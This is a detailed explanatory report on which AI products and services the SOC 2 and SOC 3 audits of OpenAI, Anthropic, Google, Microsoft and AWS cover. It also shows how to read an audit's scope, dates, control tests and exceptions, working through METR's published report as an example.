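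A product described this way may still be covered by the report. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page, as it stood in June 2026, also uses "align with" for its data protection practices, and OpenAI elsewhere includes all six products named there in its SOC 2 scope. The phrase is too vague to show whether a product is covered. For the API and its ChatGPT business products, OpenAI's security page uses "has undergone an independent SOC 2 Type 2 examination", which is a much stronger claim because it refers to a specific event.

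The July 2026 matrix predates some other products. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced a range of always-on agents, including specialist versions for organizations, on 29 September 2026. Their absence from the matrix therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's SOC reports cover them. To find out, a buyer needs a newer version of the matrix or a written answer from OpenAI.

### Consumer and business versions of ChatGPT

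OpenAI says on its Trust Portal, "Our products are covered in our SOC 2 Type 2 report". Taken literally, this would include the free version of ChatGPT and personal subscriptions such as Plus and Pro, but neither the matrix nor the announcement of the 2025 report lists any of them. The portal's opening words hint at the narrower meaning, because they describe a site for ChatGPT services "including ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu".

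In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trust Portal compliance certifications*, a customer asked whether every credential listed on the portal applied to every product listed there. Business customers can now find most of the answer in the matrix. It is less helpful to consumers because it has sections for enterprise and government products but none for personal plans.

TechRepublic said explicitly in 2023 that ChatGPT Enterprise was SOC 2 compliant and the consumer version was not. That was a journalist's summary and is now three years old, but OpenAI's later lists are consistent with it. Individual subscribers should assume that the SOC 2 report does not cover their personal subscriptions.

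Suppose an employee has a ChatGPT Enterprise account from work and a Plus subscription at home, and pastes the same confidential contract into both. OpenAI says it encrypts the text in both cases, in storage and in transit. With the work account, OpenAI does not train its models on the contract by default, and an auditor has examined the controls that protect it. With the personal account, the employee has to check the training setting, and OpenAI does not claim that an independent auditor has validated the protections. On its security page, OpenAI makes that claim only under the heading "For businesses".

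Some of the same controls may well protect both copies of the contract. If one team maintains the servers for every version of ChatGPT, the auditor may have tested that team's work. But the auditor judges controls against the commitments in the system description, and those are presumably the ones OpenAI makes to business customers. If so, Plus subscribers cannot learn from the auditor's opinion whether OpenAI keeps its promises to them.

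The matrix lists Codex as an enterprise product, but OpenAI has also offered it through personal ChatGPT plans. The tick beside Codex does not show whether the report covers its use with a personal account.

OpenAI's other credentials have different scopes. Its security page describes an AI management system under ISO 42001 that covers consumer products, business products and models. Its compliance with PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, covers only the parts of ChatGPT that support a certain kind of payment. A row of badges on a web page doesn't show these differences, so a reader has to look up the scope of each credential.

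Outsiders can check the scope of an ISO certificate more easily than that of a SOC 2 report. OpenAI's security page lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu under ISO 27001, while the matrix also includes Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for teachers and healthcare. Anyone can open the certificate on the Trust Portal to see which services it lists. When OpenAI's pages disagree about SOC 2, readers need access to the report itself to check which services it covers.

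### What Anthropic states

Anthropic publishes much less about the scope of its SOC 2 reports. It lists "SOC 2 Type I & Type II" on a help page about its certifications and says the page is about commercial products "such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API". Claude for Work consists of the Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic directs readers to a separate article for the consumer plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra).

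Because the page introduces its list with "such as", a customer cannot tell whether the reports cover every commercial product, or whether they include one that Anthropic released last month. The page also does not give the trust services categories, the dates or the auditor. Every SOC 2 report covers the security criteria, but a customer would have to read the report to learn whether Anthropic also chose availability, confidentiality or privacy.

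The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places two services, Claude for Enterprise and the Claude Developer Platform (the API), in "Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". Texas gave Claude this Level 2 certification, the higher of two levels, in April 2026 under TX-RAMP, a programme that cloud services must pass before state agencies buy them.

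"Production" systems are the live ones that serve customers, as opposed to those used for development and testing. The description also lists the ways people reach Claude for Enterprise, which are a web browser, a desktop application and Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs from the command line. This is more specific than anything on Anthropic's help page, and it suggests that the report covers an environment shared by several products.

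The certificate is still weak evidence on some points. Anthropic probably wrote the service description, which is limited to 200 words, and the certificate does not show that Texas officials compared the description with the SOC 2 report. The certificate also does not mention the Team plan, which Anthropic's help page includes under Claude for Work. If the consumer version of Claude runs in the same environment, neither document shows whether management included it in the system description.

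Whether Claude Code is covered can depend on the account rather than the software. A programmer who signs in with an employer's Enterprise account is using the service that the Texas certificate describes. If the programmer signs in on the same laptop with a personal Pro account, Anthropic's help page treats this as consumer use and points to the other article. An employer that relies on the SOC 2 report therefore needs to know which accounts its staff use, as well as which tools.

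### Lists kept by other websites

Because the developers' own pages are scattered, several websites collect vendors' credentials in one place, but these sites go out of date quickly. On 10 June 2026, StackPosture recorded that OpenAI's SOC 2 report covered the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT Team, which matched OpenAI's most recent announcement at the time. OpenAI published the matrix seven weeks later, and anyone still relying on the June entry would have thought that the report did not cover Codex or ChatGPT for Healthcare.

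It is unclear whether OpenAI is certified under ISO 42001. Efros, another website that reviews vendors, reported that OpenAI had no ISO 42001 attestation as of May 2026. By October, OpenAI's security page had a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified", but the text beside it said only that the company "maintains" a management system under the standard. OpenAI may have obtained the certificate between those dates, but in late November the introduction to its Trust Portal still omitted 42001 from its list of four ISO certifications.

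A reader could find honest support for either answer, and can resolve the question by asking OpenAI for the certificate and checking its date, scope and issuer. An entry on a third-party list is most useful when it gives the date of the last check and links to the vendor's page, as StackPosture's does, because a reader can then see whether anything has changed.

### What the public lists do not name

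The lists from OpenAI and Anthropic consist of products that customers can buy. They do not name unreleased models, the tools that the companies' researchers use, the computer clusters used for training, or model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission.

The SOC 2 reports may still cover some of these. A product list wouldn't normally include a training cluster, because customers don't buy one from OpenAI. But the system description has to include the infrastructure behind a service, and a service that runs a model needs the model's weights on its servers. The description may therefore include the weights, or at least the machines that hold them.

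Many controls also apply to a whole company. If every employee must log in with a security key, the auditor may test that rule on a sample that includes researchers. The common criteria on staff competence, risk assessment and board oversight are hard to apply to one product alone. So an examination of ChatGPT Enterprise could produce some evidence about how OpenAI runs its research, even if management drew the system boundary around the product.

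Customers should not assume that the SOC reports cover research systems or the models themselves. Texas's description of Claude refers only to a production environment, which would not normally include research systems. OpenAI mentions models when describing the scope of its ISO 42001 management system, but mentions only the API and ChatGPT business services when describing its SOC 2 examination. Both are hints that the reports concentrate on the live service.

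Anthropic describes some protections for its models without connecting them to SOC 2. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) reports that it has cybersecurity safeguards designed for model development. It also protects models with "two-party controls", under which one person cannot act alone, and checks each user's access. It runs its internal model tests on its own infrastructure, while outside testers use the API. In the Hub, Anthropic also says that it hires independent assessors to evaluate its cybersecurity and publishes the results through its Trust Center. It does not say whether those assessors tested the two-party controls, though a reader could easily assume they did.

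The boundary between the live service and the research systems affects customers who let a provider train on their data. OpenAI does not train on business data by default, but a customer can opt in through the API dashboard. Anthropic also does not train on API data by default, according to the Texas certificate. When a customer agrees to training, its data may move from the service the auditor examined to systems that neither company names in its public lists. A customer considering opting in should ask whether the SOC 2 report covers the systems that will receive the data.

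Model weights matter to many more people, since a stolen model could help criminals or a hostile government. Even if the system description includes the weights, the report might contain little about this risk, because the provider's service commitments are mostly promises to customers about their data and the service. If a developer never promised customers that it would protect its weights from foreign spies, the auditor could give a favourable opinion without considering whether the developer could stop them. There may also be several copies of the weights, so an auditor could find excellent controls on the servers that run the model for customers while a thief takes another copy from a research cluster outside the system boundary.

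## Which AI services are covered at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The SOC 2 reports of OpenAI and Anthropic cover a small number of AI products, while those of cloud companies are much broader. AWS has one main SOC 2 report for its whole platform, and the spring 2026 edition covers 188 services, according to Bajwa and colleagues. Most of these have little to do with AI. Google and Microsoft also have large reports that list AI services among many others, plus separate reports for parts of their businesses.

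Customers benefit from this arrangement because an AI service on a large cloud shares many of its data centres, login systems and staff rules with the cloud's other services, and the auditor examines these shared controls every year. But the auditor can give each service only limited attention. For instance, a sample of 40 software changes would miss at least 148 of Amazon's 188 services. A platform-wide report is therefore better evidence about shared controls than about anything specific to an AI service, such as how it stores prompts.

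### Google's list of AI services

Google Cloud publishes a list of the services in scope for SOC 2, with 35 entries under AI and machine learning. Four of them matter most to people who use generative AI:

- Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which developers use to build software on Google's Gemini models and other companies' models
- Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's data and runs AI agents for its staff
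- Gemini Code Assist, which helps programmers write code
- NotebookLM for enterprise, which answers questions about documents that users upload

Many of the other entries are older or narrower services, such as translation, speech recognition, money laundering detection and an agent that takes food orders. Some AI products appear elsewhere on the list. For example, Google lists Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses, under security.

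Google's core SOC 2 report probably covers its AI services, because none of the products that Google names as having separate reports, such as AppSheet, BigQuery Omni and Mandiant, is in the AI section of its service list. A service's presence on that list doesn't prove that the core report covers it, since BigQuery Omni is listed too. Customers should check that the report they download names the service they use.

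### How AI services entered Google's scope

Google also publishes a dated table showing which services are covered by its SOC reports, ISO certificates, payment card standard (PCI DSS) assessment and penetration testing report. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The September 2024 page lists 37 earlier versions, going back to 2017, so customers can look up what Google included at a given time.

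The table below compares Google Cloud's versions from 5 September 2024, 13 August 2025 and 11 May 2026. The first two have the same AI rows, so they share a column.

| Service, as named in May 2026 | September 2024 and August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI on Vertex AI | SOC, no penetration testing | SOC, no penetration testing |
| Gemini for Google Cloud | SOC, no penetration testing | SOC, no penetration testing |
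| Agent Assist | SOC, no penetration testing | SOC, no penetration testing |
| Vertex AI Search | SOC, no penetration testing | SOC and penetration testing |
| Vertex AI Conversation | SOC, no penetration testing | SOC and penetration testing |
| Gemini Enterprise | Not listed | SOC and penetration testing |
| Gemini Code Assist | Not listed | SOC and penetration testing |
| NotebookLM for enterprise | Not listed | SOC and penetration testing |
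| Gemini in Firebase | Not listed | SOC, no penetration testing |
| Gemini app (under Google Workspace) | Not listed | SOC and penetration testing |

Google's main generative AI service for developers was already in scope for the SOC reports in 2024. The AI entries on the list of covered services then stayed the same for eleven months, and Google added at least five Gemini and NotebookLM products over the following nine months. A new entry may be for a product that the auditor had already examined under another name. For example, Code Assist may have been covered under "Gemini for Google Cloud", a broad name for a family of assistants, before it had its own entry.

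The blanks for penetration testing are harder to interpret. Generative AI on Vertex AI had no tick for penetration testing in any of the three tables, and no tick for PCI DSS either. Google does not explain what a blank means. Testers may still have attacked much of what the service depends on, because the broader Vertex AI Platform has that tick in all three. But a customer cannot infer from a SOC tick that a service is also in the penetration testing report. A bank that needs such a test for its generative AI service should ask Google for one.

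### The consumer Gemini app and the Gemini API

The May 2026 version of Google's table is the first of these three to list "Gemini app", which appears in the Google Workspace section. That section uses terms from Google's customer agreement, so the row most likely refers to the app used with a work account. None of the tables has a row for the app on a personal Google account, so the SOC reports may not cover personal use, even though the app has the same name.

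Developers can call Gemini models through the cloud platform or through Google AI Studio, a website for trying out the models and getting a Gemini API key. AI Studio does not appear in any of the three tables or on the SOC 2 page, and neither does the Gemini API under that name. The lists are detailed enough to include Read Along, an app that helps children learn to read, so the omission is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that AI Studio is out of scope. A customer who depends on AI Studio should get a written answer.

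Coverage is clearer for the cloud platform. In a forum post, *SOC compliance for Google Vertex AI Gemini API*, a customer asked whether Vertex AI's SOC reports included the Gemini API, because this was not explicit in Google's documentation. The row for Generative AI on Vertex AI almost certainly includes it, since that service is mainly for giving developers access to models.

A company could easily overlook the difference between the two routes. Suppose a programmer builds a prototype with an AI Studio key, and the company later puts the prototype into use without changing the key. The company may have a Google Cloud contract and a copy of the SOC 2 report, but its prompts go through a service that Google does not list as in scope.

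### Microsoft's list of AI services

Microsoft's public pages include much less detail. Microsoft directs readers to the Azure SOC 2 report or a page about audit scope for a list of services in scope. A 2024 copy of the audit-scope page has no SOC list either and refers readers to two appendices in another document, *Microsoft Azure Compliance Offerings*.

Microsoft lists some online services in its Azure audit documents but gives Azure's own services a single line. For the US government's FedRAMP programme, it publishes a table with a line for each service, so there seems to be no security reason not to do the same for SOC 2.

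Microsoft now calls **Azure OpenAI** "Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models", after Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's SOC pages do not name the service. The best public evidence that it is in scope is a document on Salesforce's compliance site titled "SOC 2 Report - Azure OpenAI". That title may just be Salesforce's label for the general Azure report, but Salesforce presumably chose the document because it covers the service. Customers can check this in the report.

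**Copilot.** Microsoft uses the name "Copilot" for several products, and they don't all fall under the same report. Microsoft says the Azure report covers Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. Office 365 services have a separate SOC 2 report, where readers would expect to find Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook. However, Microsoft's public table of Office 365 services does not name this assistant.

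That omission is weaker evidence than AI Studio's absence from Google's lists, because Microsoft's table is incomplete and out of date. One entry covers a group of small services "including but not limited to" those it names, and some of these, such as StaffHub and Kaizala, no longer exist. Microsoft also splits the Office 365 examination into core services and microservices, issues a report on each, and commissions Type 1 examinations of new services mid-year. A customer may therefore have to search several documents for Microsoft 365 Copilot and check whether it appears only in a Type 1 report.

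None of these pages lists the consumer version of Copilot.

**Models from other companies.** Microsoft sells some Foundry models directly and supports them. Others come from "partners and community", with partners supporting their own models. Microsoft's contract terms classify partner models that it does not sell directly as "Non-Microsoft Products". These pages do not discuss SOC reports, but they show that a model can appear in Microsoft's catalogue without Microsoft being responsible for running it.

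Customers can also run some models on what Microsoft calls managed compute, where Microsoft puts a copy of the model on virtual machines reserved for the customer. Despite the name, the customer manages this infrastructure, although Microsoft says Azure's data, privacy and security commitments apply. A favourable opinion on Microsoft's controls won't protect a customer who leaves one of these machines open to the internet.

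### Amazon's list of AI services

Amazon Bedrock gives developers access to models from Amazon, Anthropic and other companies. AWS lists the services in scope on its website and in its SOC 3 reports. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) covers October 2023 to September 2024. The services in scope include Bedrock, the assistants Amazon Q Business and Amazon Q Developer, and SageMaker, a service for building and training models.

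Some entries have exclusions. For example, AWS's entry for SageMaker excludes the members of the public and outside vendors' staff whom customers can use to label data. If a hospital stores scans in SageMaker and pays a vendor's staff to mark tumours on them, AWS's report covers the storage but not those workers.

Some entries also have a start date. One service was added on 15 August 2024, so the report covers less than seven weeks of its operation in the year-long period. Bedrock has no start date, which suggests that the report covers it for the full year.

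Bedrock is almost certainly still in scope. It was on AWS's list for C5, the German government's cloud-security catalogue, as updated in January 2026, and on its FedRAMP list as updated on 11 November 2026. However, the C5 entry excludes Amazon Bedrock Marketplace, which offers additional models. AWS may also exclude it from SOC, so customers who use Marketplace models should check.

New features can be in scope before an auditor has tested them. AWS treats the generally available features of a listed service as in scope unless it specifically excludes them, and has them "reviewed and tested at the next opportunity for assessment". A customer can therefore adopt a new Bedrock feature months before any auditor examines it.

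AWS has followed a similar order with a whole service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which is a set of tools for running AI agents. AWS says in *Compliance validation for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that it has completed an internal assessment of the service for SOC and many other programmes, and that outside auditors will test it in their next audit cycles. A reader skimming the page could easily mistake the internal assessment for an auditor's opinion. The page is probably a little old, because it describes AgentCore as still pursuing FedRAMP compliance, which it had achieved by November 2026. The SOC auditor may have tested it by now too.

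Coverage also depends on location. AWS lists the regions and data centres that its SOC 3 report covers, and it has a separate SOC 2 report for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026. AWS describes the SOC 2 report as an opinion on the design and implementation of controls, which suggests it is a Type 1. A customer who moved an AI application there from another AWS region would need the Sovereign Cloud report, and might get weaker evidence than before.

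### Categories and auditors

The reports also differ in the trust services categories they cover.

| Report | Categories | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud and Workspace | Not given on the public SOC 2 page | Ernst & Young and Coalfire |
| Microsoft Azure | Security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality | Not named on the public SOC 2 page |
| Microsoft Office 365 | All five | Not named on the public SOC 2 page |
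| AWS | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | Ernst & Young |

Google names two auditors but does not explain which firm examines which report.

The AWS report includes an opinion on the privacy criteria that covers Bedrock, but the Azure report has no such opinion for Azure OpenAI. Companies that send personal information to Azure OpenAI therefore don't get the same evidence about matters such as notice and consent. This does not show that Microsoft protects personal information less well, and the Azure report still covers security and confidentiality, which include many of the controls that prevent leaks.

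Unlike the AWS report, the Azure report includes processing integrity, but a category may apply to only some of a platform's services. Microsoft's *Azure and Azure Government SOC 3 Report* for April 2017 to March 2018 used a separate passage on the scope boundary to define where processing integrity applied. That report is old, but the current one may have similar limits. Azure OpenAI customers who care about this category would need to check that it applies to the service they use.

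### Renamed services

Cloud companies rename their AI services so often that a customer may search a report for a service and wrongly conclude that it is missing. Google's Generative AI App Builder became Vertex AI Conversation, which is now Agent Conversation on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The May 2026 table still used the Vertex AI names, so a SOC report from the first half of 2026 may use them too. Google gives the former names of many services in brackets on its SOC 2 page.

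Some of the new names are also easy to confuse. Gemini Enterprise is an assistant for a company's staff, while Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is the developer platform formerly called Vertex AI. Google lists them separately, so finding one on the list does not prove that the other is in scope.

Microsoft's pages have the same problem. One lists Power Virtual Agents, the former name of Copilot Studio, and another calls the same product "Copilot Studios". Before searching a report, a customer should list every name the service had during the period the report covers.

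### An example: one model, two routes

An insurance company that wants Claude to summarize medical claims can buy access directly from Anthropic or use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The model may be the same either way, but different companies handle the claims data.

If the insurer uses Anthropic's API, it should start with Anthropic's SOC 2 report. The report should cover controls such as limits on who at Anthropic can read the claims and procedures for deleting them. The insurer may also need reports from the cloud companies that rent computing power to Anthropic.

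If the insurer uses Claude through Bedrock, the model runs on Amazon's infrastructure. The insurer sends its claims to AWS and relies on AWS's promises, so it should start with AWS's report. Anthropic's report mostly covers systems that never receive these claims. Likewise, a customer who calls GPT through OpenAI's API needs OpenAI's report, and one who calls it through Azure OpenAI needs Microsoft's.

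Claude in Microsoft Foundry is a harder case because Microsoft and Anthropic split responsibility. Customers can choose between two versions, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). Microsoft's infrastructure processes the prompts and outputs in the Azure-hosted version, while Anthropic's does so in the Anthropic-hosted version, where the data may leave Azure. Anthropic says in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that, even on Microsoft's infrastructure, it operates the inference (running the model to produce answers) and is the data processor (the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf). Microsoft's launch announcement gives the same account.

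| How the insurer reaches Claude | Who runs the model | Whose infrastructure processes the claims | Reports to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic's, including rented cloud servers | Anthropic's, and its cloud hosts' if left out |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | AWS's |
| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Anthropic's and Microsoft's |
| Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's, including rented cloud servers | Anthropic's, and Microsoft's for Azure logins and access |

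Both reports may omit some controls. For the Azure-hosted version, Microsoft could leave Claude out of its system description because Anthropic runs it, and Anthropic could leave out the servers because they belong to Microsoft. Both reports would be proper, but nobody would have examined, for example, whether Anthropic's engineers can copy claims from a server in Microsoft's data centre. Neither company's public pages rule out this gap, and Anthropic's list of commercial products is open-ended, so it is unclear whether it includes Foundry.

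Anthropic has warned customers not to assume that its assurances apply on every cloud. Sondre (2026) quoted documentation for Cowork, Anthropic's workplace agent, in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, a question on Microsoft's support site. The documentation's statements about compliance and data location applied only to Bedrock and Vertex AI, with equivalent guarantees for Foundry "coming". Sondre asked in April, before the Azure-hosted version launched, but InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the guarantees about data location still did not extend to Foundry. These statements are not specifically about SOC reports, but a customer who moved from Bedrock to Foundry and kept the same compliance paperwork would have been relying on promises that did not cover Foundry.

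Bedrock may also have a gap where Anthropic, which trains Claude, delivers a copy of the model to AWS. If someone altered the model during delivery, the insurer could receive unreliable summaries even though AWS's servers were secure. Possibly neither company's report covers this step.

The insurer can resolve much of this uncertainty by asking each company in writing whether the system description in its current SOC 2 report includes the servers and staff that process the insurer's prompts to Claude on this route. If both say no, or each refers the insurer to the other, the insurer has found a gap in what the reports cover.

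### The hosting service and the model

AWS is unusually clear that its SOC 3 report covers Bedrock, the service through which customers reach the models, but not the models themselves. In the report for the year to September 2024, AWS says that the foundation models on Bedrock (large general-purpose models from Amazon and other companies) are "not included in the design of the controls".

AWS similarly states in a footnote to its FedRAMP list that, for models hosted on Bedrock, the certification includes secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring. These all protect the systems around the model and the data that goes in and out, but none concerns whether the model's answers are accurate or safe.

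Google's and Microsoft's lists work the same way, though their SOC pages do not say so as plainly. Google has one entry for generative AI on its developer platform, however many models the platform offers. If Google added a model tomorrow, neither the entry nor the SOC 2 report that customers can download would change. The auditor could not have examined anything about that model, because it was not on the platform during the period the report covers.

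A company that sells software built on Bedrock can therefore truthfully tell its customers that the model runs on a service covered by AWS's SOC 2 report, but it should not call the model "SOC 2 compliant". If the company used Bedrock to adapt a model with its customers' support emails, AWS's controls could help keep the emails and the adapted model private. The auditor's opinion would not cover whether the adapted model repeated one customer's email to another.

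## Reading the dates, tests and results, and what the public summary removes

METR's published SOC 2 report is a good one to practise reading. It is about 40 pages long and covers only the security category, but it has the main parts of a much longer report from a cloud company. It is a Type 1 report, so it describes controls on a single day, 1 August 2025.

### The four parts of METR's report

**The auditor's opinion.** Insight Assurance gives a favourable opinion on the system description and on the design of the controls. The opinion on design holds only "if its controls operated effectively as of that date" and if AWS, which hosts the platform, carried out the controls expected of it. The auditor therefore assumed that METR's controls worked and did not test whether they did. METR used the carve-out method for AWS, so the auditor did not examine AWS's controls.

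In **management's assertion**, METR's managers make the same two claims in almost the same words. The assertion is a page long and mainly useful for checking that the system's name and the date match those in the opinion.

**The system description.** METR's platform runs automated tests of AI models in sealed-off environments. METR's system boundary includes the machines that run the tests, the databases, a web page for viewing results, and a service called Middleman that passes requests to the models. The tools for releasing new code, storing passwords and sending alerts are also inside, but "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts are not". If an engineer copied a confidential test result into a sandbox to investigate a bug, the copy would be outside the system the auditor examined, though some company-wide controls, such as the software that manages employees' laptops, might still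 protect it.

In the description, METR also assumes that AWS guards the data centres and destroys old hardware, and it reads AWS's SOC 2 report every year to check. METR states that its users need no controls of their own. Companies that sell to the public often list such controls, and customers should look for them because the auditor's opinion may depend on them. Microsoft lists them at the end of its SOC reports, under "User Entity Responsibilities", according to its *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 Type 2*.

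A short passage covers events after 1 August. METR had no significant incidents, but it had switched its main testing tool from an older program, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. The description was therefore a little out of date when the auditor signed the opinion on 16 December 2025, 137 days after the date it covers.

**The criteria and controls.** The last part lists METR's controls under each of the 33 common criteria. These three are typical:

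- CC6.1.2: METR's databases of sensitive customer information "are encrypted at rest", meaning while in storage.
- CC6.2.1: METR "conducts access reviews on a quarterly basis for the in-scope system components".
- CC7.4.1: "The company tests its Incident Response Plan at least annually."

The list has about 140 numbered entries, but METR has far fewer separate safeguards, because the same control can count towards several criteria. Scanning for software vulnerabilities appears under eight criteria. Criterion CC6.4, on physical access to data centres, has no METR control because METR leaves that to AWS.

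Some entries make sense only alongside the system description. For example, one control requires METR to remove departing employees' access within a set time, which the description gives as three days.

A control's wording can also be looser than the company's practice. One of METR's controls requires logins to include a "unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys" (MFA is multi-factor authentication, and SSH keys are files that identify a user to a server). Because of the "and/or", a password alone might satisfy this control. On its website, METR describes a much stricter rule, under which its central login system accepts only FIDO2, a standard designed to defeat fake login pages. METR may have tightened its rule between August 2025 and February 2026, when it published that page, or it may have described a strict rule loosely in the control. Either way, the auditor's opinion covers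 the looser wording.

How much a Type 1 report can establish depends on the control. An auditor can check on one day whether a database is encrypted. For quarterly access reviews, the auditor could read METR's procedure and look at the most recent review, but would give no opinion on whether METR carried out the others.

### What a Type 2 report adds

A Type 2 report has the same basic layout, with more evidence in the last part. Fragment (2025), which makes accounting software for developers, published its Type 2 report for 10 February to 10 May 2025. The title refers to the controls' "Operating Effectiveness" as well as their design, and the section on criteria and controls adds "Tests of Controls".

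In that section, the auditor describes how they tested each control and what they found. If METR commissioned a Type 2 report, two entries might look like this invented example:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR reviews access every quarter | Inspected the records of two of the year's four reviews | No exceptions noted |
| METR removes departing employees' access within three days | Compared leaving dates with account records for all five employees who left | Exception: one account stayed open for 11 days |

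Management can reply to each exception. Here, METR might explain that the responsible manager was on holiday and that it has since automated the process. The auditor normally gives no opinion on these replies, so a reader should check whether the same exception appears in the next year's report. Microsoft advises readers of its SOC 1 report to search for "Management Response" near the end.

How much "No exceptions noted" tells a reader depends on the test listed beside it. Asking an employee whether reviews took place gives weaker evidence than inspecting the records. Sample size matters too. Suppose an auditor picks 25 software changes at random from thousands and finds that engineers approved all 25 properly. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − *p*)^25, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 11%. So a clean sample of 25 is good evidence that engineers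 don't routinely skip approval, but they could still be skipping it for one change in ten.

The length of the period affects what the auditor can test. Fragment's report covers three months, as does the *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* that the software company Iterative published for 9 September to 9 December 2024. In that time, a quarterly review happens about once, and an annual test of an incident plan may not happen at all. OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 covers a period long enough for two quarterly reviews. Its next report covers a full year, which is long enough for four reviews and at least one run of any annual control, so it is stronger evidence.

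### How a favourable opinion can include exceptions

Auditors have no fixed number of exceptions at which an opinion stops being unqualified. Linford & Co's *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?*, a guide by an audit firm, leaves the decision to the auditor's judgment and lists what to consider:

- how many controls had exceptions, and how those controls relate to each other
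- what effect the exceptions have, separately and together
- whether another control made up for the failure

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination?* adds how likely a failure is to lead to errors in customers' data and how large those errors could be.

The account in the example stayed open for 11 days. If the next access review would have found any account the company had missed, the damage was limited, and the auditor could reasonably give an unqualified opinion. If the company had also skipped that quarter's review, nothing would have caught the mistake. Those two exceptions together are more serious than two unrelated ones, such as a late performance evaluation and a missing signature on a code of conduct.

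A customer may also reasonably disagree with the auditor about which exceptions matter, because the auditor considers a broad range of customers. A hospital that sends patient records to an AI service might care a great deal about a single delay in removing an account that the auditor considered minor. With the detailed results, the hospital can judge for itself.

### What a SOC 3 leaves out

Google's (2019) public SOC 3 for its cloud platform covers 1 November 2018 to 31 October 2019. It is old but shows the format well. Management's assertion takes one page and the accountants' report two. Two attachments follow, one describing the system and the other giving Google's main commitments to customers.

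| Part | METR's SOC 2 Type 1 | A SOC 2 Type 2 | Google's SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | Yes, for one day | Yes, for a period | Yes, for a period |
| Management's assertion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System description | Yes | Yes | Yes, written for the public |
| Controls listed under each criterion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests of each control | No | Yes | No |
| Results, including exceptions | No | Yes | No |
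| Management's replies to exceptions | No | Yes, if there are any | No |

A SOC 3 can still contain useful detail. Google uses an asterisk to mark services that were in scope only from 1 May 2019, halfway through the period. Three of the 14 AI and machine learning services have one, including AutoML Tables, a tool for building models from tables of data. A customer could learn from the public report that the auditor had examined at most six months of controls for that service.

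The opinion is also narrower than in a SOC 2. Ernst & Young concludes that "Google's controls over the system were effective throughout the period", but gives no separate opinion on whether the system description meets the AICPA's criteria. It also states that it did not evaluate Google's cybersecurity risk management programme, so the report is not a verdict on Google's security in general.

The most important omission is the exceptions. Suppose auditors find no exceptions at one AI company and 12 at another, all of which they consider minor. Both companies receive unqualified opinions. Their SOC 2 reports would show the difference in exceptions, but the opinions in their SOC 3 reports could be identical except for the names and dates. Someone who reads only the SOC 3 reports could not tell that the results differed.

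This is true of current SOC 3 reports too. Google Cloud bases its SOC 3 on the same scope as the related SOC 2, and AWS describes its own as a summary of the SOC 2 that includes the auditor's opinion. Microsoft says a SOC 3 consists of management's assertion and the auditor's opinion on it. A public SOC 3 gives the exact period it covers and is good evidence that the auditor found no failure serious enough to change the opinion, but it contains almost no evidence about smaller failures.

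### How old the evidence is

The most important date in a Type 2 report is the last day of the period, because the auditor's opinion does not cover anything after it. The auditor signs the report later; Ernst & Young signed Google's 2019 report 48 days after the period ended. The provider may then take more time to post the report, and customers often read it months after that. A report that seems new on a trust portal can therefore already contain fairly old evidence.

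The table shows the age of several reports on 6 December 2026, counted from the last day covered.

| Report | Period | Age on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | 159 days |
| Google Cloud and Workspace, core reports | 1 August 2025 to 31 July 2026 | 128 days |
| AWS, spring edition | 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 | 250 days |
| AWS, autumn edition, if issued on schedule | 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 | 67 days |
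| METR, Type 1 | 1 August 2025 only | 492 days |
| Anthropic | Not public | Unknown |

**OpenAI.** OpenAI gives the exact periods of its last two reports in announcements on its Trust Portal. The earlier report covers 1 January to 30 June 2025 and the later one covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, with no gap between them. If OpenAI keeps to yearly periods, the next report will cover the year to 30 June 2027, and the current one will be more than 12 months old when OpenAI replaces it. OpenAI may issue a report sooner, since it has changed the length of its period before.

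**Google.** Google Cloud publishes a calendar instead of announcing each report. It issues its core SOC 2 reports every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. By that calendar, the report for the year to 31 July came out in late September, and the one for the year to 31 October is due in late December. The age of 128 days assumes that Google has kept to this schedule. Its newest report is normally between two and five months old.

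When quarterly reports each cover a year, consecutive reports overlap by nine months. If a control at Google failed in September 2025, the exception would fall within the periods of four reports in a row, and a customer comparing them should count it as one failure.

**Amazon.** AWS issues SOC 2 reports twice a year, normally nine or ten weeks after the period ends. Before relying on the spring report that Bajwa and colleagues announced, a customer should check whether the autumn one is out.

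Anthropic lists its Type 1 and Type 2 reports without dates, so outsiders need a copy or a written answer from the company to tell how old the evidence is.

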